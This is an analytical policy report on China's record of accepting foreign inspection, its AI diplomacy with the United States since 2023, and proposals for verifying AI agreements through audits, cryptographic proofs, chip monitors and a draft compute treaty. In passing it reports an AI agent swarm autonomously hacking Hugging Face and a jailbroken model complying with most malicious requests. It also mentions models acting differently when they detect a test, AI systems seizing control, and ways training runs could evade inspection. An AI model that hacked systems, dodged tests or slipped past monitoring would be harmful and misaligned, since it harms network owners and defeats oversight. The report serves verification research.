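If China cared only about status, we would expect it to have refused, because an American agency was inspecting Chinese firms under an American law that amounted to an ultimatum. The equal terms that Chinese regulators advertised had little practical value, because hardly any American companies list their shares in China, but they made the agreement easier to defend at home.

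The departure of the state-owned companies complicates the lesson, because Beijing may have moved the most sensitive companies out of reach before it let inspectors see the rest. The protection was incomplete, since the board said it could still examine audits from the years when those companies were listed. Even so, the case shows that enough pressure can open ordinary commercial records, though it doesn't show that the same pressure would have opened records Beijing considered real state secrets.

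### Who may check China's emissions?

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States wanted other countries to be able to check whether China was meeting its new carbon-intensity target. China said it would publish its results but would not accept international verification. It argued that governments had agreed two years earlier to verify developing countries' efforts only where rich countries helped to pay for them, and China was paying for its own. Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei said China would discuss its actions with others as long as the process was not intrusive and did not infringe its sovereignty.

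Outsiders had good reason to want China's data checked. In 2015 the country's own statisticians raised their figures for past coal use by as much as 17 percent in some years.

A day before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks were due to end, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said Washington would help to raise $100 billion a year for poor countries, but only if all the major economies accepted transparency. If China refused, other developing countries would lose the most, and China risked being blamed by governments whose support it wanted. In the compromise, China agreed to report every two years and accept "international consultations and analysis" that respected its sovereignty. A year later, governments added that the process would be neither intrusive nor punitive.

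The Paris Agreement went further by having international experts review reports from every country, with some flexibility for developing countries. China takes part in these reviews. The experts can ask questions and recommend improvements, but they have no right to visit power stations.

Military secrecy explains little of China's resistance to outside checks on its emissions data, since coal statistics reveal few defence secrets. A demand for equal treatment explains more, but only if equality can include different rules for poorer countries, which China considered fair. International experts were already reviewing rich countries' emissions data in 2009, so the United States was asking China to move closer to what it accepted itself. Concern about growth may also have mattered, since outside checks could have become a first step towards binding limits.

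### Early COVID-19 data

The WHO's rules require governments to report dangerous outbreaks and share information about them, but the WHO can't inspect a country that withholds it. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome of the new coronavirus by early January 2020, but the health authorities were ordering laboratories not to publish without permission. A team led by the Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome on 11 January anyway, and officials closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". China's State Council Information Office now cites the sharing of the genome as an example of China's international cooperation.

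A year later, seventeen international experts went to Wuhan to study the origins of the virus with seventeen Chinese colleagues. They visited the Huanan seafood market and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. They asked for the individual records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019 but received mostly summaries. Chinese officials said privacy law prevented the visitors from copying the records or taking them away.

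In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second stage of its investigation into the origins of covid-19, which would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, rejected the plan as arrogant towards science, and Chinese officials said investigators should look in other countries. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at the Wuhan market or information about safety at the laboratories.

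Privacy is a weak explanation, because researchers routinely remove names from medical records. Investigators might have blamed local officials for allowing a dangerous trade in live animals, or a state laboratory for an accident. The Party had presented its control of the virus as proof that its system worked, so either finding would have hurt its claim to protect the public. Of all these cases, this one best fits the performance view, which predicts concealment when officials may be at fault.

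China also complained that it was being singled out. In a sense it was, but investigators had good reason to start in Wuhan, where the first known cases were. China's refusal drew harsh criticism but no specific penalty. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and later on wine. It gave other reasons for the tariffs, but other governments could see that calling for an inquiry might hurt their own exports.

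### What separates access from refusal

| Case | What inspectors could see | Who they were | Same rules for others? | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban | Declared plants, former weapons factories, Japanese weapons | International staff | Yes | Lost trade, less pressure on Japan | Access |
| Nuclear safeguards | Civilian sites on China's list | International staff | Same as the other four recognized nuclear powers | Low | Limited access |
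| Test-ban stations | Tremors, sound and particles in the air | Chinese operators, with data going abroad | Yes | Low | Slow access |
| Company audits | Complete working papers | American regulators | Yes, for foreign auditors of US-listed companies | Low until 2020, then very high | Refusal, then access |
| Test-ban inspections | Any suspicious area, with some sites shielded | International staff | Yes | Isolation if China rejected the treaty | Accepted with a higher bar |
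| Emissions data | National figures and methods | International experts | Not in 2009, mostly since Paris | Blame from poorer countries | Refusal, then mild review |
| Early COVID-19 data | Patient records, market and laboratory data | Experts chosen by the WHO | On paper | Criticism | Mostly refused |

In these cases, equal treatment is a poor predictor of whether China accepts inspection. China fought hard over test-ban inspections that would apply to everyone, yet it let in American auditors under a law that Congress wrote. Equal treatment seems to affect the wording China asks for more than it affects whether China lets inspectors in. The Paris reviews are the best evidence that equal treatment can affect more than the wording.

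Military secrecy explains why China offers only civilian nuclear sites for inspection and why it feared that test-ban inspectors would spy, but not why it refused to share coal statistics or patient records.

Legitimacy is the best explanation of what happened in Wuhan. It explains the audits less well, because proof of fraud at a coffee chain hardly threatens the Party. If anything, Beijing opened the audits partly to protect growth, so concern for performance can lead it to allow inspection or refuse it. A forecaster would need to know whether the inspectors were likely to find something the public would blame on the state.

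How much China would lose by refusing explains its decisions better than any other single factor, mainly because of the audit case. But China also accepted safeguards and monitoring stations when it had little to lose by refusing, so a combined rule fits better. China has accepted checks without much pressure where it chose or declared the sites, or ran the equipment itself. It resisted where outsiders could choose what to examine, and gave way only when refusing would have meant losing something specific that it wanted, which was not the case in Wuhan.

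That rule came from looking at the results, so it needs testing on cases that weren't used to form it. The *Yinhe* is a small test. China allowed the search after American pressure had kept the ship waiting at sea for weeks, which fits the rule. But the Chinese government also knew that the ship was carrying nothing illegal and expected the search to prove it.

### Seven cases are very few

There are seven cases and at least four possible explanations, so judging one case differently could change the ranking. Counting the test-ban rules as access, because China eventually accepted inspections, would leave less resistance to explain. Dropping the audit case would remove the strongest support for the price explanation. The cases also run from 1989 to the 2020s, and China became much harder to pressure during that time.

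The way cases enter the record probably also makes China look more open to inspection than it would be if other countries asked for whatever they wanted to see. Governments seldom make formal requests that they expect China to reject, and China can turn down informal ones in private. Negotiators also weaken treaties until the main parties can accept them, as they did with the chemical weapons ban, so the access China grants under a finished treaty partly reflects what the drafters left out.

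The bias is worst for military sites. The closest examples are the former weapons factories and the small laboratories that members of the chemical weapons ban must declare if they make warfare agents for defensive research. China declared those places itself, and the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential. China did not let foreigners search a working military site that it had tried to keep secret in any of the seven cases, so we can't tell from them what, if anything, would make it do so.

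## What China has agreed to on AI since 2023

None of the AI agreements China has joined requires it to admit inspectors, so its record consists mostly of texts it has endorsed or declined to endorse. The table lists the main texts since 2023, excluding China's own initiatives such as WAICO.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Joined | Joined |
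| November 2023 | American declaration on military AI | Stayed out | Wrote it |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | Joined | Joined |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI | Co-sponsored | Wrote it |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI risks, Seoul | Attended, didn't sign | Joined |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Declined | Joined |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons, Lima | Agreed | Agreed |
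| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive AI | Joined | Declined |
| February 2026 | Military AI text, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Joined | Joined |
| September 2026 | AI incident channel and dialogue | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen | Agreed, by the American account | Agreed |

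China accepted eight of these thirteen texts and the United States accepted ten, but all three American refusals date from Trump's second term. Of the six texts from 2025 and 2026, China accepted four and the United States accepted three.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, China signed a declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the danger. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips about two weeks earlier, but the chip dispute didn't stop China from endorsing the warning.

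Britain held part of the second day without China. In that session, ten governments, the European Union and several AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This was an early attempt at shared testing, but because China was absent, it doesn't show whether Beijing would have accepted.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul six months later, China attended the ministers' meeting but didn't sign their statement. The statement was more specific than Bletchley's, describing abilities that would signal severe risk, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and committing governments to work on thresholds for such risks. China may have objected to the detail, and may also have resented the leaders' session the day before, which again took place without it.

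American authorship alone doesn't stop China from supporting an AI resolution. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and that July the United States co-sponsored China's resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI.

### Two versions of a promise about nuclear weapons

China has joined some international statements on military AI and declined others. In The Hague in 2023, it joined about sixty countries in a general call for responsible use. It then stayed out of a US-written declaration on the same subject, and in September 2024 it declined the longer blueprint that about sixty countries endorsed in Seoul. Two months later in Lima, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting.

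The Seoul blueprint had also called for human control of nuclear weapons. Concern for status could explain why Beijing refused the idea in a text from a conference led by South Korea and the Netherlands, then accepted it in talks with the United States, as one of two equal powers.

But the blueprint was broader than the Lima sentence. It called for human control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision, which could cover the radars and satellites that warn of incoming missiles. China has been building such systems, and AI could help it interpret their data faster. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government that wanted more freedom in how it used AI had good reason to prefer it. Because the wording changed along with the partner, the comparison isn't a clean test of status.

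By February 2026 the United States had become reluctant too. At the next military AI conference, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, but the United States and China did not.

### How the incident channel came about

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

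Trump and Xi returned to the idea of talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts differ on what they agreed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes an agreement to start new talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but didn't formalize it.

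In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok write that this and other incidents made calls for independent testing and common standards more urgent. In a September statement to Axios, Scott Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared risks with China and expected the talks to cover models with and without published weights.

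Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He hoped to agree on protocols for runaway agents and dangerous non-state groups, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong news item. China accepted the channel within a week. The proposal's American origin evidently wasn't an obstacle, although the terms applied to both sides.

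Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The two countries had already held talks in Geneva, but the ministry's description shows that Beijing put AI on the same agenda as tariffs. This might make bargains easier, since a government can exchange a concession on one subject for a concession on another, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

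### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The main American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington. China's State Council published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and their sentences on AI are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

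The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council expected it "in November 2026". The two sides also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name itself matters little, but if Washington reported an agreement on vocabulary that Beijing then ignored, that is a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for a claim that Xi accepted something.

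Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In the Hugging Face attack, an American company's agents attacked a private platform where Chinese companies also publish models. The September texts would support treating that attack either as an urgent matter for Beijing or as something for two companies to sort out.

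Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries should name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. He thinks a channel can work without much trust, because it only requires both sides to admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

Earlier hotlines give less cause for optimism. In two crises the telephone line worked, but nobody on the Chinese side was willing to talk. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

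Officials may also be unsure which line to use. Wu reports that China's account of the Washington summit also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. If one military's AI system disabled a civilian network, officials would first have to decide whether that was a military incident or an AI incident.

### Did the November round take place?

Nobody seems to have announced an agreement. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would have been a first step towards shared testing, although comparing methods is much less demanding than letting the other side examine a model.

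Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. That day China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs, had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). No similar announcement about an AI session had come to light by early December.

Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the American fact sheet in September. Either way, the only AI result made public from Shenzhen was the understanding about military decisions. If officials also agreed on contact points, a definition of an incident or ways of testing models, they did not disclose it.

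### What "involved" means in Shenzhen

The public account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent, who described it in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These are very different promises. Both navies have guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow. The first promise seems to rule out that mode, while the second allows it as long as shooting down a missile doesn't count as a major operation. Neither navy seems likely to switch off its defences because of a remark on television, so the narrower promise is more likely.

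"Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Xi and Biden endorsed in Lima. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved, even if software chose all of them. But the Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional operations, while the Lima statement dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

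China's earlier position suggests that it gave up little. In 2022 it told UN negotiators that the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable included those that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn to behave in ways their users didn't expect. Few militaries would want such weapons, and a government can oppose them while still automating most of what its armed forces do.

### Staying out of the Paris Call

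On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

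China had agreed to exchange alerts with Washington less than two months earlier, so opposition to alerts in principle can't explain why it didn't sign this text. A supporter of the status view would point out that a small group of mostly Western signatories produced the text, while the September channel treated China as one of two AI powers. But the United States, Google and Meta also stayed out, so Beijing did not risk isolation. China and the United States have also both stayed out of the complete ban on landmines.

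China's absence from the Paris Call is also weaker evidence than an explicit refusal would be. China may have objected to it, or its leaders may have paid little attention to a text that only six governments signed.

### What Chinese officials say about AI risk at home

Chinese leaders reject a slowdown in AI development, but they also talk about the dangers of AI. At Davos in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, compared safety measures to the brakes of a car, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. He also called disorderly competition between countries a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people fail to act on. That April Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

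In Ding's comparison, the brakes are there so that the car can go faster. Officials who think this way can sincerely support testing and emergency plans and still refuse to slow AI development. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi likewise paired guarding against risks with cooperation and called for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

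The most detailed official text on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The first version, in September 2024, warned that AI systems might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The second, a year later, put more emphasis on loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is now at version 3.0. All versions are guidance for companies and regulators on which risks to consider, and a regulator can't punish a company just for departing from them.

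China's binding rules deal mostly with what AI systems tell the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The technical requirements that regulators use call for a set of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those that testers ask. The first risk category in the requirements is content that violates "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

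The 2023 measures don't apply to a model that a company builds but doesn't offer to the public. A very capable model might first escape its developers' control during internal use, where these rules are weakest. In January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI safety into national legislation, but its article on AI mostly directs the state to improve oversight and gives companies few specific duties.

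The binding rule most relevant to the AI incident channel is a general cybersecurity rule. Since November 2025, it has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. This gives Beijing a legal way to learn quickly that an AI agent has broken into a network or shut one down. The rule probably wouldn't cover a model that gave someone instructions for making a weapon. A frightened manager or city official might also disobey it, as the early weeks of COVID-19 showed.

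Beijing has thus written firm rules on misinformation and political dissent, which could cause the Party trouble now, and addressed catastrophic risks mostly through guidance. This fits the performance view, in which leaders act first on visible problems, but a government concerned mainly with controlling information would write much the same rules.

### What companies promised and whether they did it

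In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an association with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect data, disclose what their models can and can't do, and study the risks of the most advanced systems. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

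The Seoul commitments of May 2024 asked companies to set a level above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Sixteen companies signed at first, of which only Zhipu was Chinese. Four joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 that defined this level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below it.

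Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety policies, and anyone can check whether they did. In March 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, all of them among the seventeen non-Chinese signatories. France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung were among the five others. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy. Three companies are too few to prove much about Chinese firms in general, but Zhipu's failure is notable because it had signed both sets of commitments.

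The December 2024 commitments are harder to check, because a company can test a model without telling anyone. Less than a month after they were made, DeepSeek released its R1 model with a technical report that barely covered dangerous uses. A version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025 included safety tests. Later that month, CAISI reported that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models CAISI tested.

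CAISI's result suggests that DeepSeek's promise to red-team, even if DeepSeek kept it, did little to make the tested model safer. The result doesn't show that DeepSeek broke the promise, since a company can red-team its own model, find that the safeguards fail and release it anyway. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny.

Western companies have a mixed record too. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the February deadline, then missed its own date for the final version. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company had published a framework. According to now財經, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

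Publishing a framework therefore shows only that a company kept the easiest part of the Seoul promise. The harder part is holding back a dangerous model, and outsiders rarely learn enough to tell whether a company faced that choice. American firms also publish more about their models, which makes some of their failures easier to find. Chinese regulators may know more than the public does about Alibaba's or DeepSeek's testing.

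### How the three views do against this record

All of the views predicted that Beijing would accept the incident channel, so its acceptance doesn't support one over another. They differ over what Beijing would report, but those predictions are untested because there is no public record of either government using the channel.

The status view explains well why China is absent from the American declaration on military AI, which other countries could only join. It explains less well the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted, and the incident channel, which Washington proposed. None of the thirteen texts bound China without also binding the United States, so the view's most useful prediction remains untested.

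At least in 2023 and 2024, a text's specificity predicted whether China accepted it somewhat better than its authorship did. China accepted the general call in The Hague but declined the detailed blueprint that followed. It also accepted the warning at Bletchley but declined the statement about thresholds. The arguments from power and secrecy both predict this pattern. Lim and Kok also report that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up with the United States, which fits the power argument in particular. But the evidence is only two pairs of texts, and Beijing might have disliked other features of the conferences that produced the more specific ones.

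This record is far better evidence of what China will accept than of whether it will comply, because China gave up little by accepting most of these texts and none of them lets another government verify compliance. If China automated part of its nuclear decision-making, in breach of the Lima statement, the United States would have to find out through its own intelligence, and China would have to detect a US breach the same way.

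Beijing also can't agree to commitments that nobody offers. The Straits Times notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of AI's danger to humanity with Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing a new UN scientific panel on AI.

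Xi can therefore call for human control and global rules with little risk that Washington will respond by asking him to sign a binding limit. Until an American president makes such an offer, China's statements about AI safety and the American assumption that Beijing would refuse will both remain largely untested.

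## Which ways of checking an AI agreement Beijing might allow

Although no offer has been made, researchers in both countries have begun working out how each side could check a binding limit on AI. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, described three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. All three need a specific claim to check. An outsider might verify, for example, that no company used more than a fixed number of calculations to train a model, but nobody can verify that a country's AI is "safe".

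### Overseers, proofs and monitors

Oversight means sending inspectors or auditors to a company to read its records, question its engineers and test its models. They may learn much more than the agreement requires, such as how the company trains its models or which government agencies rent its computers. The host can withhold only what the rules allow. This approach is the most mature, because governments could send inspectors as soon as they agreed on the terms. It resembles the American inspections of Chinese audit papers if the inspectors choose what to read, and the visits to chemical plants if China declares the sites first.

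Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other party the result, with cryptographic proof that it used the right code and data. For example, a Chinese company could show that its model had refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon while keeping the model's weights secret.

But a proof covers only the data that went into it. A company could prove that one training run stayed under a limit while doing a second, larger run in another building. The technique is also immature for this purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow checking tasks, but nobody yet knows whether that protection would hold against a hostile government. China has never accepted anything quite like this. The nearest parallel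 is its climate reporting, in which it publishes national totals and keeps power stations' records at home. Cryptography would let China handle AI records the same way, but would make them much harder to alter later unnoticed.

The infrastructure approach puts the check inside the chips or the data centre. A chip might log its own computations, or a meter might measure how much power a row of servers draws. Outsiders would see how much computing was being done, but not its purpose. Cameras, meters and seals are mature technology, and the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Monitors inside chips are further off, with one estimate giving two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government. The closest Chinese precedent is the network of nuclear test-ban monitoring stations, where Chinese staff run the equipment and the data go abroad.

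Beijing would care a great deal about who makes the monitoring devices. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes heightened Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors in American chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks could be ready in about a year, and Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor future international agreements. But the checks are meant to enforce American export controls, so Beijing would have good reason to see them as part of those controls.

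### Dong Ting's case for proof before trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that the two countries shouldn't wait to rebuild trust before they cooperate, though diplomats often propose that order. Dong points out that Cold War arms control negotiators used seismometers, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

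For AI, Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm those records without seeing a model's weights or data. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test.

This proposal addresses two Chinese objections. Joint design answers Dong's complaint that American institutions write safety standards around American products, and hiding the weights and data addresses the concern about secrecy. Dong also admits that AI is hard to verify, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. A single certificate would therefore give little assurance, and the checks would have to continue after release.

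Dong is an academic and doesn't speak for the government. The essay also leaves open whether foreigners should enter Chinese data centres, which would be the real test of Beijing's willingness to accept checks.

Daley gives a reason to doubt that better verification tools will settle how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology couldn't determine the right number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

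He expects a similar problem with AI. A government that fears spying will release less data, which makes the other side more doubtful and leads it to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis can make this worse. Even if Beijing released only the total activity of its chips, an American AI system might combine those figures with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when a Chinese company was preparing a new model.

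### What would be feasible within five years

The most thorough study of feasibility is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which companies could spread training across many small data centres, algorithms could improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

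Even so, they found that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Projects that pool resources for a shared goal are already verifiable. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years, because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals examine them. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would probably be just as hard to check.

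In one of their schemes, engineers would install single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres. The two countries would also set up a data centre that both had examined and trusted, possibly in a neutral country, to process sensitive records and release only the result. This should appeal to Beijing more than letting inspectors read the records, although somebody would still have to install the devices and check that nobody had tampered with them.

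*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. It doesn't cover how China and the United States would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The Oxford forecast depends on governments making the effort. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, but neither government has announced a joint programme to develop them.

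### A treaty with numbers in it

A complete draft agreement makes it easier to judge what Beijing might allow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign.

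The treaty would limit computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers can't do without it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs free of controls. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23.

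These limits are low enough to ban a training run that a Chinese company has already done. DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 calculations to train its V3 model. The power argument predicts that Beijing would accept a ceiling its companies can't reach, but this one is much lower. The limits apply equally to everyone, which should make them easier for Beijing to accept on the status view. But companies could keep using models they had already trained, and the best of those are American. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

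#### Declaring the sites

China would have 120 days to find every group of connected chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s and put the chips in facilities declared to an international technical body. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university laboratories and local cloud companies as well as the largest developers.

China has declared chemical plants under a similar duty, but it would find declaring data centres harder. It can choose which civilian nuclear sites to leave out, but it would have no such choice here, and military and intelligence data centres would count too. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners, but the owners would still have to show that nobody was using the sites for banned training.

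#### Counting the chips

China would also submit a register listing the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even from one Chinese city to another, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

Serial numbers could reveal which Nvidia chips had reached China in breach of American export controls. Beijing would probably ask for an amnesty before handing over the numbers. Washington would also learn from the register how many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese companies were making, and the treaty would put monitors in the chip factories.

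Monitoring the factories would also raise the question of Taiwan's status, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it would resist any new one that seemed to treat Taiwan as a state.

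#### Checking the training runs

Before any run above 10^22 calculations, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They couldn't take data away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training.

An American official could therefore stop a Chinese company from training a fairly small model, and a Chinese official could do the same to OpenAI. The terms are equal, but they would let each government closely examine the other's methods.

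Declared sites would also be monitored continuously, for example with cameras and power meters. Inspectors could also check the cables that connect the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. If inspectors confirm that the cables are all slow, they can be fairly confident that nobody is using the chips for large-scale training.

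The draft allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, up to twenty a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each one needs the unanimous approval of a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so Beijing could veto any such inspection on its own territory. This protects China far more than the test-ban treaty does, where 30 of 51 votes are enough to approve an inspection. The veto makes China more likely to sign, but it also makes the inspections less useful, although using it would arouse suspicion.

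The whistleblower rules might be harder for Beijing to accept than the inspectors. Each government would have to protect people who reported violations to the technical body or to another country, and offer asylum to those who fled. Beijing, which closed a laboratory the day after scientists there published a virus genome, would find this very difficult.

### Why a monthly visit is too late

Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and each does 4×10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Together they do 4×10^17 a second, so they would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do 10^24 calculations. The table uses the same speed per chip for sites of other sizes.

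| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 (monitoring begins) | Time to reach 10^24 (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

These times may be too long. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and keep their chips busier. On those assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach the banned level in about 12 days.

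An inspector who came every 30 days could miss a training run that began and ended between visits. Three such runs could fit between updates of the chip register. Large data centres need continuous records because they could finish a forbidden run within a day. Visits would still help confirm that the meters worked and that nobody had added chips or faster cables.

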